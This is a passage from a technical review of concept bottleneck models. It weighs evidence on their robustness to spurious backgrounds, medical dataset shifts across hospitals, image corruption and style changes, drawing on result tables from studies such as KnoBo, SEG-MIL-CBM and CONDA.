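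This is weak evidence for tight routing, because the models differ in other ways and the same paper elsewhere lists ProbCBM among the designs that let extra information through.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, ran a different test. They trained on ordinary CUB photographs, with no planted link between species and background, and replaced the backgrounds only at test time. All the models used the same type of image network:

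| Model | Ordinary photographs (%) | Random new backgrounds (%) | Black backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 72.5 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| Soft CBM | 74.2 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| ProbCBM | 76.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| CEM | 79.0 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Coop-CBM | 79.1 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| RECEM (their model) | 79.8 | 64.1 | 65.0 |

On random new backgrounds, every model lost at least 15 points of accuracy, even though none had been trained to associate species with backgrounds. Plain black backgrounds were almost as damaging, so the models had trouble even when the background wasn't misleading. CEM and coop-CBM lost most of their lead over the soft CBM, as expected if part of that lead came from the natural backgrounds. Rounding each concept to present or absent, as the hard CBM does, didn't help. That model passes on the least information and was the least accurate on every test set.

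RECEM adds training objectives to a CEM. One separates out features unrelated to the concepts, and another pulls each concept's vector toward its average across images. Its lead over the plain CEM grew from 0.8 points on ordinary photographs to 3.9 on random backgrounds. The averaging makes the vectors vary less between images, which fits Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' explanation for ProbCBM. Cai and colleagues didn't include a standard or multitask network in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether concept models as a group do better.

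Rounding may fail to help because the concept scores depend on more than the named part. Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders on the CUB concepts alone, then tried to recover the species from the scores. They succeeded for 72% of images with an ordinary network, which can use the whole image for each score, but for only 43% when they restricted each score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Much of the information about the species therefore came from outside any single patch. Because they cropped the images to the bird, most of this information probably came from other parts of the bird, but in an uncropped photograph an encoder could use the scenery in the same way.

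Doing well on new backgrounds also doesn't prove that a concept score measures the concept it is named after. In the patch-restricted model, scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly responded to the head, because the head is a good clue to the species and all birds of a species had the same concept labels. A "black tail" score that depends on the head could remain accurate on any background.

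### Methods designed for misleading backgrounds

Researchers who study spurious correlations usually test on Waterbirds, which also combines CUB birds with scenes from Places. It has only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and two kinds of background, water and land. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which for ordinary networks tends to be the accuracy on a mismatched group, such as waterbirds on land.

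Several standard methods target this problem directly. Reweighting gives rare combinations of object and background more influence during training. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Last-layer retraining refits only the image network's final layer, using data in which the groups are balanced.

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, compared concept models with two of these methods. They also built a second test, Pawrious, from generated images of dogs. In its training set, 90% of companion dogs stand in snow and 90% of working dogs in a jungle. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

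| Method | Waterbirds | Pawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.1 | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM (their model) | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | – |

The two concept models that score the image as a whole did worse than an ordinary network on both tests. On Pawrious, the post-hoc CBM classified only 19% of its worst group correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been relying on the background. These models don't use human concept labels, and the label-free CBM's list can include things commonly seen around each class. If "snow" is on the list, the layer doesn't stop the final predictor from using it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) found the same reliance on background concepts in two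 other concept models on Waterbirds. Restricting the list to bird concepts and retraining raised accuracy on the weakest groups by 6 to 13 points.

Eisenberg and colleagues took many of these figures from earlier papers, and the image networks differ, so small gaps mean little. The gap to the standard methods on Waterbirds is larger and is consistent with results in other papers. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% for Group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for Group DRO and 87.6% for simple reweighting.

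Part of Group DRO's advantage comes from knowing which group each training image belongs to, while SEG-MIL-CBM trains without group labels. JTT ("just train twice") is a fairer comparison because it needs group labels only for the validation set. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* reports 86.7% for JTT, still almost 15 points above the best concept model in the table.

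The success of last-layer retraining also suggests that an ordinary network has already learned features that distinguish the birds well on any background. Its main fault is that the final layer gives the background too much weight, which retraining can correct without a concept layer.

SEG-MIL-CBM is the one concept model here that clearly beat the ordinary network on both tests. It cuts the image into regions, scores the concepts in each region and learns how much weight to give each one. To find out which parts mattered, Eisenberg and colleagues removed them one at a time on Waterbirds, using a different image network from the one in the table:

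| Version | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 71.3 |
| No training toward the concept names | 72.0 |
| Whole image as a single region | 68.7 |
| All regions weighted equally | 66.5 |

The second row is close to the reverse of the missing multitask experiment. It keeps the narrow layer but removes the training that ties each unit to a named concept, and worst-group accuracy didn't fall. Choosing among regions helped by a few points. The names made no measurable difference at this stage, though the software had used them earlier to decide which regions to cut out. In a separate check on 1,000 test images, keeping only the foreground regions raised this model's worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%.

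On this evidence, the standard methods are the better choice for someone who is worried only about misleading backgrounds and can label at least a validation set by background. The strongest evidence for concept layers is still the result on TravelingBirds, where people had chosen concepts that describe only the bird. Running the multitask network on that dataset would show how much of the 13-to-15-point gain comes from the layer.

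## Do concepts from medical knowledge help across hospitals and patient groups?

Concepts from medical knowledge help a lot when a misleading cue in the training data reverses at test time. On ordinary data from new clinics and devices, the reported gains are mostly a few points, and accuracy still drops substantially. The large gains come in large part from outside data and from specifying in advance the direction in which each concept should affect the prediction.

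The hospital, the patient's position or the patient's age can mislead a network that classifies medical images. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) gives the example of a network that labels a healthy old person's chest X-ray as Covid-19 because of the person's age.

### How KnoBo builds its concept layer

The broadest test of this kind is of KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), a method proposed by Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They suspected that image networks lack useful built-in assumptions about medical images. To check, they trained a linear classifier on the outputs of an untrained network. On everyday photographs, this gave 31% accuracy, compared with 16% for a classifier trained on raw pixels. On X-rays and skin images, the untrained network was no better than raw pixels. KnoBo supplies the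 missing assumptions from medical documents in three steps.

A search program retrieves documents about each diagnosis, and GPT-4 turns them into yes/no questions that someone could answer from the image alone, such as "Is there lung collapse?" The questions cannot name the diagnosis. The program then uses each new question to search for more documents. For X-rays and for skin images, the researchers aimed for 200 questions and kept the 150 that their classifiers could answer most accurately.

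The second step trains a classifier for each question on outside images. For X-rays, these come from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection with radiologists' reports. For each question, a language model labels 2,000 reports by whether they imply a yes answer, and a logistic regression is then trained to predict that label from the image features. Skin images had no such reports, so GPT-4V, a model that accepts images as input, generated captions for 56,590 of them.

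Finally, a linear label predictor learns the diagnosis from the 150 concept scores. A language model has decided in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and the training loss penalizes departures from those signs:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{N N_C}\,\big\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \big\rVert_1.$$

Here L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, W holds the weights for N diagnoses and N_C concepts, and every entry of W_prior is +1 or −1. The second term, called the prior loss, pushes the predictor to use every concept, since no entry of W_prior is 0. If this term dominated completely, the predictor would just tally the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the links in the training data would not affect its weights.

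### Ten tasks with a reversed link

Yang and colleagues built ten tasks, each with two possible answers. In the five skin tasks, a model decides whether a lesion is benign or malignant. In three of the X-ray tasks, it decides whether a patient has atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) or an effusion (fluid around the lung), and in the other two, whether the X-ray shows any abnormality. In training, all images with one answer come from one group, such as men, and all images with the other answer come from another, such as women. At test time the groups are swapped.

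This is harsher than the Waterbirds test, where a few training images break the link between bird and background. Reweighting and Group DRO depend on such images, and there are none here. A model can learn that the cue is misleading only from outside knowledge or data.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Holds" means that the link is the same as in training. The "ordinary" columns come from ten other datasets with no planted link:

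| Model | X-rays: holds | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: holds | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/14 | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Language-shaped learning | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
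| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

ViT-L/14 is a large image network, and the linear probe trains only a linear classifier on top of its frozen features. (The 70.5 for KnoBo seems to be a slip. It is the average of four of the skin tasks, without the hospital task, and all five average 71.9.)

When the link seen in training is reversed, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network by 42 points on X-rays and by 23 or 24 on skin images. When the link holds, it trails by 7 and 10 points, respectively. On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network by 3 points, but the linear probe does slightly better, so that gain doesn't require a concept layer. On ordinary skin images, KnoBo trails by 6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the skin captions, which were written by a model instead of clinicians and covered fewer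 images.

### How good is 59 percent?

The test sets contain equal numbers of both diagnoses, so guessing would score 50%. KnoBo's average on reversed X-rays is therefore only 9 points better than a coin toss. The fine-tuned network's 17% is far worse than a coin toss, because it follows a cue that now points the wrong way. Much of the 42-point gap comes from KnoBo following the cue less often. The results for single tasks, again in percent with the link reversed, make this clearer:

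| Misleading cue | Fine-tuned ViT-L/14 | Language-shaped learning | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 30.9 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| X-rays: age | 3.2 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| X-rays: standing or lying down | 2.7 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| X-rays: race | 48.2 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| X-rays: source collection | 0.1 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| Skin: sex | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 61.3 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin: site on the body | 38.3 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
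| Skin: skin color | 59.2 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 10.0 | 27.9 | 77.5 |

On X-rays, KnoBo did well when the cue was sex or race. For position and source collection, its results were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing on test sets of 300 and 1,000 images. For age, it was clearly below 50%, so it still relied on age. This may be because many abnormalities are more common in old people, so even accurate concept scores would carry information about age.

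The list of concepts can also explicitly include a spurious cue. Two medical students reviewed samples of the generated questions and judged some irrelevant to diagnosis, including whether the lesion is on an extremity and whether it involves the face or scalp. Those are the two groups in the body-site task. If KnoBo's list included such questions, that may help explain why body site was its weakest skin task.

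A complete reversal is also an unlikely thing to meet in a clinic. More often a link weakens. If a share q of new patients still follow the training link, and the images are otherwise similar, accuracy is

$$q \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{holds}} + (1-q)\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{reversed}}.$$

With no link, q is one half, and KnoBo would get about 74% on X-rays, compared with 57% for the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuned network does better only if more than about 86% of X-ray patients, or about 72% of skin-image patients, still follow the training link. KnoBo's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a full reversal of the link, though it shrinks quickly as the link gets closer to its old strength.

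### The layer, the outside data or the expected signs

All the models in the comparison started from image networks trained on the same outside images and text, so that training doesn't explain differences in their results. The concept labels still could, but one baseline, language-shaped learning, used those too. It fine-tunes the image network to match outside images to the same questions, then trains a linear classifier on all of the network's features, without a concept layer. This baseline is close to the control that the bird experiments lacked.

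On reversed X-rays, language-shaped learning reached 55.1%, so about nine tenths of KnoBo's gain over the fine-tuned network was available without a concept layer. However, KnoBo was also better when the link held and on ordinary X-rays, so the layer preserved more accuracy for a similar amount of robustness. On skin images with the link reversed, KnoBo led language-shaped learning by 13 points, mostly because of the hospital task, where it scored 77.5% against 27.9%. A network that keeps all its features can still tell the two hospitals apart, and its last layer can learn to use the difference, whereas KnoBo's last layer receives only 150 concept scores. This result is the best evidence in the study that restricting what the last layer receives helps.

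One weakness is that the outside skin images come from the same archive as the test tasks. The two sets share no images, but the outside set may include images from both hospitals, which would let the concept classifiers learn to handle images from either. The outside X-rays came from a different collection than the test X-rays, and KnoBo scored only 52.3% on the equivalent X-ray task.

The concept classifiers may also learn part of the diagnosis itself from the outside data. The question "Is there lung collapse?" follows the rule against naming the diagnosis, but atelectasis is lung collapse. A classifier trained on outside reports to answer that question has more or less learned to diagnose atelectasis from data without the planted link. This is fine for a hospital that wants a reliable tool, but it is weaker evidence that a layer of intermediate properties generalizes better.

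Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo:

| Version | X-rays: holds | X-rays: reversed | Skin: holds | Skin: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |
| Without the expected signs | 91.6 | 48.1 | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| CLIP scores instead of trained concept classifiers | 87.8 | 51.5 | 83.7 | 69.4 |

The expected signs add almost 11 points on X-rays but hardly matter on skin images. Without them, KnoBo does worse on reversed X-ray data than language-shaped learning, which has neither a concept layer nor expected signs. It is still fair to credit the concept layer with some of the X-ray gain, because nobody can say in advance whether an unnamed feature should count for or against a diagnosis.

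A concept layer without these additions did little to improve robustness. LaBo, the model from *Language in a Bottle*, generates concepts separately for each dataset and scores them with CLIP. When the link was reversed, it beat the linear probe by 4 points on X-rays but trailed it by a fraction of a point on skin images. The hybrid post-hoc CBM used KnoBo's list of concepts, also scored with CLIP, plus a side channel that corrects the concept-based prediction using the raw features. Its results were nearly identical to the linear probe's, as one would expect if the cue went through the side channel.

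The medical documents made little difference. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without them, average accuracy over the held and reversed links was 72.9% on X-rays and 78.4% on skin images. With PubMed, a database of medical articles, it was 74.3% and 78.3%. With textbooks it was 72.0% and 77.5%, both lower than with no documents. Documents do let a doctor trace each question to its source, and they raised accuracy on ordinary skin images by 1 or 2 points. But GPT-4 seems to have been able to write most of the questions that mattered for robustness without them.

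The questions also don't need much training data. Training each one on 100 reports instead of 2,000 lowered the average on the X-ray tasks with a planted link by less than 2 points.

### Telling the model how concepts bear on a diagnosis

*SkinCon* (2023) gives another reason to think that expected signs are useful. The paper, which introduced a set of skin images with concept labels from dermatologists, describes a concept model that learned to treat a scar as evidence that a lesion is benign. Scars often accompany harmless conditions, but skin cancer that returns tends to appear near the scar from an earlier removal. Such a model could miss those cases even if its concept scores were correct.

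Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, let a radiologist decide which of 11 findings can result from which of six diagnoses. (One of the six is "no relevant finding".) Their model, XpertCausal, works from disease to finding. Let y be the set of diagnoses a patient has. The probability of finding k is then

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk}),$$

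where η_jk is the chance that diagnosis j produces the finding and λ_k allows for findings that none of the diagnoses explains. The radiologist's table sets η_jk to zero for implausible pairs, and training adjusts the rest. To make a diagnosis, the model applies Bayes' rule, which combines these probabilities with how common each set of diagnoses is.

XpertCausal scored an AUROC of 0.797, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. The same model with all links learned from data scored 0.763, a concept model with a decision tree 0.736, and an ordinary network 0.683. The gap between the first two models is the most informative because they share a concept encoder and differ in what the radiologist contributed. The ordinary network again lacked the concept labels.

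The design keeps how common each disease is separate from how diseases produce findings, so a clinic with fewer sick patients could in principle enter its own disease frequencies and leave the rest of the model unchanged. That would address the earlier example of swelling and arthritis. But Rafferty and colleagues tested the model only on MIMIC-CXR, with frequencies estimated from its training set. Such gaps in testing are common. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports good results on two chest X-ray datasets but lists as a limitation that its generalization across domains is untested.

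Yan and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier X-ray concept model on data with misleading cues. Yang and colleagues report that it had good accuracy on shifted data but lost a lot of accuracy on familiar data. The survey by some of the same researchers adds that results depended on which model scored the concepts. BioViL, a medical-image model, gave promising results, while MedCLIP, another medical model, did about as well as general-purpose CLIP.

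### New clinics and devices without a planted cue

Most hospitals that adopt a model will have different equipment and patients, with no cue deliberately reversed. The evidence here is less encouraging. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on one collection of eye photographs and tested them on five others. Their method, LCRReg, has no concept layer. It pushes a network's internal activations toward directions that represent microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. To find those directions, they pasted microaneurysms from a few labeled images onto photographs of healthy eyes. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, in percent:

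| Model | Familiar photographs | Average of five new collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary network with LCRReg | 94.7 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 96.4 | 59.8 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM with LCRReg | 95.2 | 61.2 |

Guessing gives 50% on this measure, so every model lost most of its ability to detect the disease. The concept methods recovered 1 to 4 points of a 40-point loss but scored up to 2 points lower on familiar photographs. The improvement from adding LCRReg was statistically significant, but none of these models would be fit for use in the new clinics. The hybrid CBM also has a side channel, so it is unclear how much of its gain came through the concepts.

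In a separate test, Corbetta and colleagues added artificial markers to the training photographs that correlated with the diagnosis, then switched the markers at test time. LCRReg helped substantially and beat a multitask network that learned the concept as a side task. But when they tuned LCRReg's settings on validation images with the same markers as the training set, most of the benefit disappeared, because the tuning favored models that used the markers. They had to use settings from an experiment with simple geometric shapes instead. Almost any of these methods is similarly hard to tune without knowing which cue is misleading.

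Concept models for blood cells show similarly large drops in performance. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs to classify white blood cells into five types using 11 concepts, such as nucleus shape and granule color. The F1 score, out of 100, was above 99 on images like those in training, but only 66 and 54 on two datasets with different stains and imaging devices.

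To reduce the loss in scores, they asked a pathologist to rank how important each concept is for each cell type. An extra training term rewards the model if removing an important concept changes its prediction a lot and removing an unimportant one changes it little. This raised the scores on the new datasets from 66.3 to 70.5 and from 54.5 to 58.4. Random rankings gave 67.4 and 52.7, which suggests that the gain came from the pathologist's knowledge, although the uncertainty ranges with and without it overlap. In the same study, similar guidance added 1 to 4 points for skin lesions in a new dataset with more varied skin tones.

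*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same training term on the same datasets with two image networks, and the results were worse. Of six F1 scores on new data, four fell, one rose and one stayed the same. The largest drop was from 27 to 10. The paper reports single figures without uncertainty ranges, so the effect may be small and vary between runs.

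Neither study included an ordinary network, so we can't tell from them whether concept models work better or worse than other models in new laboratories. They do show one way that a medical concept can fail. Cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, looks mostly blue in the training images and pink in one of the new datasets. A pathologist would use the concept "blue cytoplasm", but it partly describes the stain. A fixed label predictor doesn't adjust for a new laboratory's stain the way a pathologist does.

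He and colleagues suggest adjusting the concept scores using four to eight diagnosed images per class from the new laboratory, without retraining anything. Their method finds concepts whose scores have become erratic, sets the misleading ones to zero, and doubles useful ones that have become too faint. With one of the two image networks, trained without the pathologist's rankings, four images per class raised accuracy on the pink-stained cells from 37% to 55%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reached 76%, but accuracy on the original laboratory's images fell from almost 100% to 63%. With the other image network, fine-tuning reached 87% on the new cells, compared with 76% for the concept adjustment, and still got 96% on the old ones.

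## Do concept layers withstand noise, blur and new image domains?

Concept layers usually don't help with noise, blur or a change from photographs to drawings. In most tests, a linear classifier on the same image features is more accurate than the concept model on both clean and altered images. There are a few exceptions, and some repairs recover part of the lost accuracy.

### Following the damage through the model

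In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues traced how image corruption affects each stage of three concept models that use the same frozen CLIP encoder. They fitted the rest of each model on clean images and corrupted only the test images.

The label-free CBM uses concept names from GPT-3. The post-hoc CBM does the same on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, but on the CUB birds it learns one direction in CLIP's space for each of the 112 human-labeled attributes. DCBM's concepts are unnamed clusters of image crops.

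Four of the ten corruptions are standard ones: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate faulty sensors and dirty lenses, with dead pixels, missing lines or covered patches. The table shows averages over all ten at the highest of five severities:

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Images whose top concept changes (%) | Rank correlation of concepts | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
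|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 70 | 91 | 0.41 | 27 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 75 | 83 | 0.48 | 35 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 72 | 82 | 0.48 | 32 |
| DCBM, birds | 76 | 100 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 75 | 94 | 0.44 | 23 |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 78 | 89 | 0.49 | 29 |

Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most, to 5–9% on ImageNet and 3–8% on birds. Covering a large patch of the image was the mildest corruption on ImageNet and left about half of the answers correct.

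The CLIP vectors changed less than the concept rankings. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and corrupted versions of an image, which is 1 if they point the same way, averaged 0.72. This is an angle of about 44 degrees, so the vector has already changed considerably before it reaches the concept layer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vector's direction is largely preserved and that the damage shows mainly in the concept scores.

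To see how small changes in the scores become large ones, take DCBM. It first converts its 2,048 scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a typical score is about 0.0005. It then standardizes each score a_k with the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k from clean images:

$$\tilde a_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

In one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, random dead pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because σ_k for this concept is only 0.00003, this small change lowered the standardized score from +4.4 to +1.6. The model then predicted "American egret", another white bird.

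Clean photographs also differ by only a few hundred-thousandths on these scores, and the label predictor has to tell them apart, so the division by σ_k doesn't cause the problem on its own. The standardized numbers mean that corruption can move a score further than the usual difference between two photographs. The other two models don't compress their scores into such a narrow range, and their rankings change nearly as much.

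Someone monitoring DCBM could easily miss the failure, because the scores still add up to 1 and the length of the score vector changes by less than 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring ranks instead, but this requires a clean copy of the image for comparison, which isn't available when the model is in use.

### Does a changed top concept matter?

A change in the top-ranked concept often matters less than it appears to from the table. A list of 4,589 phrases is likely to contain many near-synonyms, and a tiny change in the scores can swap two of them. Also, only about 1% of the label predictor's weights in the label-free and post-hoc models are nonzero, so an average ImageNet class uses about 46 concepts, and the top-ranked concept may have no effect on the answer.

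A model's concepts can change a lot with little effect on its accuracy. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, covering small spots at the lowest severity changed DCBM's top concept in 81% of images but lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Similarly, motion blur reshuffled the cockatoo's concepts about as visibly as the dead pixels did, but the model still recognized the bird.

Near-duplicate concepts can't explain all of the change in rankings. If concepts only traded places with their synonyms, the ranking as a whole would barely change, but its correlation with the clean ranking fell below 0.5 for every model in the table. The post-hoc CBM also changed its top concept more often on birds, with 112 concepts, than on ImageNet, with 4,589, although the bird attributes overlap too, since they include the same color for several body parts. So the explanation does change under heavy corruption,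 but under light corruption the share of images with a new top concept exaggerates the problem. Grouping synonyms before comparing the ranks would give a better measure, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

### The same features without a concept layer

A linear probe is an especially good control for concept models of this type. In the label-free and post-hoc models, the concept scores are a linear function of the CLIP vector φ(x), and the label predictor is linear as well:

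$$\hat y = W C\,\phi(x) + b.$$

Each row of C is the direction for one concept. A linear probe learns a single matrix in place of the product WC, so it can represent any classifier that the concept model can. Comparing the probe with the concept model tests whether using the named directions helps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested zero-shot CLIP, which needs no training on the task. It compares the image's vector with the vectors for the class names and picks the closest. Accuracies in percent, with corrupted images at the middle severity, were:

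| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |
| Linear probe | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

The probe beats every concept model in every column. On ImageNet, corruption lowers its accuracy by 23 points, about the same as the 22 points lost by both the label-free and post-hoc models. Since the probe has no concept layer, most of the loss must already be present in the CLIP vectors. The reshuffled concepts are a problem for anyone reading the explanation, but on ImageNet they seem to add little to the drop in accuracy.

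On birds, the concept layer seems to make things worse. The probe loses 22 points, the post-hoc CBM 27, the label-free CBM 35 and DCBM 41. The post-hoc CBM uses human-labeled attributes and loses the least of the three concept models, which is mildly encouraging for human-specified concepts. But the models also differ in the number of concepts and in how they were trained, and the post-hoc CBM is still 8 points behind the probe on corrupted images.

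### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concepts move much more under corruption than others. Zhang and colleagues measured this for each concept k by comparing its score ā_k on clean and corrupted copies of the training images:

$$d_k = \text{average of } \big|\bar a_k(\text{corrupted}) - \bar a_k(\text{clean})\big|,$$

taken over images, corruption types and severities. They then dropped the concepts with the highest d_k and retrained the label predictor on clean images. (For the bird model with human-labeled attributes, whose scores have no common scale, they divided d_k by the score's standard deviation first.)

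On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy rose by 1.3 points for DCBM, 1.1 for the label-free CBM and 0.7 for the post-hoc CBM. On birds, the gains were 9.5, 3.2 and 1.8 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point, except for the post-hoc CBM on birds, which lost 1.6. Random subsets of concepts of the same size never beat the original model on corrupted images, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer concepts.

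The improvement doesn't depend on knowing the corruption in advance either. When the researchers left one corruption out of the calculation of d_k and tested on that one, all three models still improved on both datasets. But some of the ten corruptions are quite similar, such as random dead pixels and salt-and-pepper noise, so leaving one out is a fairly easy test.

Ordinary tuning can match the small ImageNet gains from pruning. When the researchers refitted the label predictor on the full list of concepts and retuned its penalty on large weights, DCBM gained 1.1 points on corrupted images and the post-hoc CBM gained 1.3. Both also gained about 3 points on clean images, where pruning slightly lowers accuracy. The label-free CBM got worse. DCBM's larger gain on birds is harder to dismiss, but DCBM was the most fragile model before pruning, and its concepts have no names. No pruned model matched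 the linear probe.

In DCBM, stable concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and fragile ones came from slivers. Shrinking the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side raised the median d_k from 0.044 to 0.106. At a bank size of 200 concepts, crop resolution explained about half of the advantage over a random subset on ImageNet. Crop resolution has no obvious counterpart for named concepts, so these results give little guidance on which names to choose.

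### From photographs to paintings and sculptures

A change of artistic style can make a concept model mislabel an image even if its encoder identifies every concept correctly. A model trained on photographs may learn to recognize apples by "red color" and "round shape". In a pencil sketch of an apple, the encoder would correctly find no red, so a label predictor that relies on red would be wrong.

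Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, tested this by training CLIP-based concept models on photographs and evaluating them on other kinds of images. These are the accuracies on the new images, in percent:

| New images | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | CBM with human-written concepts | Same CBM with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings of birds | 52.8 | 61.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
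| Clipart of animals | 90.3 | 86.8 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| Sculptures of animals | 82.1 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| 3D renders | 66.3 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 |

Before the penalty, the concept model trailed the probe by 3 to 11 points on all four. The gap was much smaller on photographs, at 3.5 points for birds and under 2 for the others. A post-hoc CBM with concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of facts about everyday things, did better, beating the probe on sculptures (76.7%) but not on paintings (54.4%) or clipart (84.8%).

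The penalty discourages the model from relying on concepts that depend on style. GPT-3.5 first lists kinds of images, such as sketches and clipart. For each kind and each class, CLIP computes the difference between two phrases, such as "a sketch of an apple" and "a photo of an apple". Multiplying this difference by the concept directions estimates how much each concept score would change, and the penalty is

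$$L = \text{average of } \big|\,W\,\hat a_{\text{style}}\,\big|,$$

where â_style holds the estimated changes. If the penalty is zero, a change of style leaves the answer alone, at least as far as CLIP's text vectors describe that change correctly. This resembles Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's advice to choose concepts at right angles to the confounders, except that it adjusts the weights and leaves the list alone.

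The penalty added 2 to 5 points on new images and slightly improved accuracy on photographs. It needs no images from the new domain, so it is easy to try. However, the same penalty should also work on a probe, because the differences between phrases are vectors in the same CLIP space that the probe uses. The probe in the table was trained without the penalty, so the last column isn't evidence that the concept layer itself helps.

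Zero-shot CLIP did best on three of the four sets despite being the worst on photographs. Both the probe and the concept models seem to have lost some of CLIP's original ability to handle other styles when they were trained on photographs.

### Adapting the concept layer after deployment

Another approach is to adjust the concept layer once the new images arrive. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *CONDA*, the published version of their 2024 paper, do this without any labels for the new images. They need the original model and a summary of the concept scores for each class in training. For each batch of new images, the method works as follows:

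1. It guesses a label for each image, using the answer of zero-shot CLIP or a linear probe, whichever is more confident.
2. It moves the concept directions so that each image's scores lie close to the training scores for its guessed class and far from those of other classes. A penalty keeps the directions near their original positions.
3. It retrains the label predictor to give the guessed labels, using few concepts.
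4. It adds a handful of new concept directions, with their own weights, and discourages them from duplicating the old ones. A program can look for names for them afterwards.

The second step minimizes the logarithm of D_own/D_other plus the penalty. D_own is the distance from an image's concept scores to the average for its guessed class, and D_other is the mean distance to the other classes. Both distances account for how much the scores vary and correlate within a class.

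They tried this on five kinds of shift. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are small photographs with 15 types of corruption. In their version of Waterbirds, the link between birds and backgrounds reverses completely. In Metashift, cats appear with sofas or beds in training and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images show both with shelves. Camelyon17 tests tissue slides from a new hospital. The table gives accuracy on the shifted images in percent, averaged over classes:

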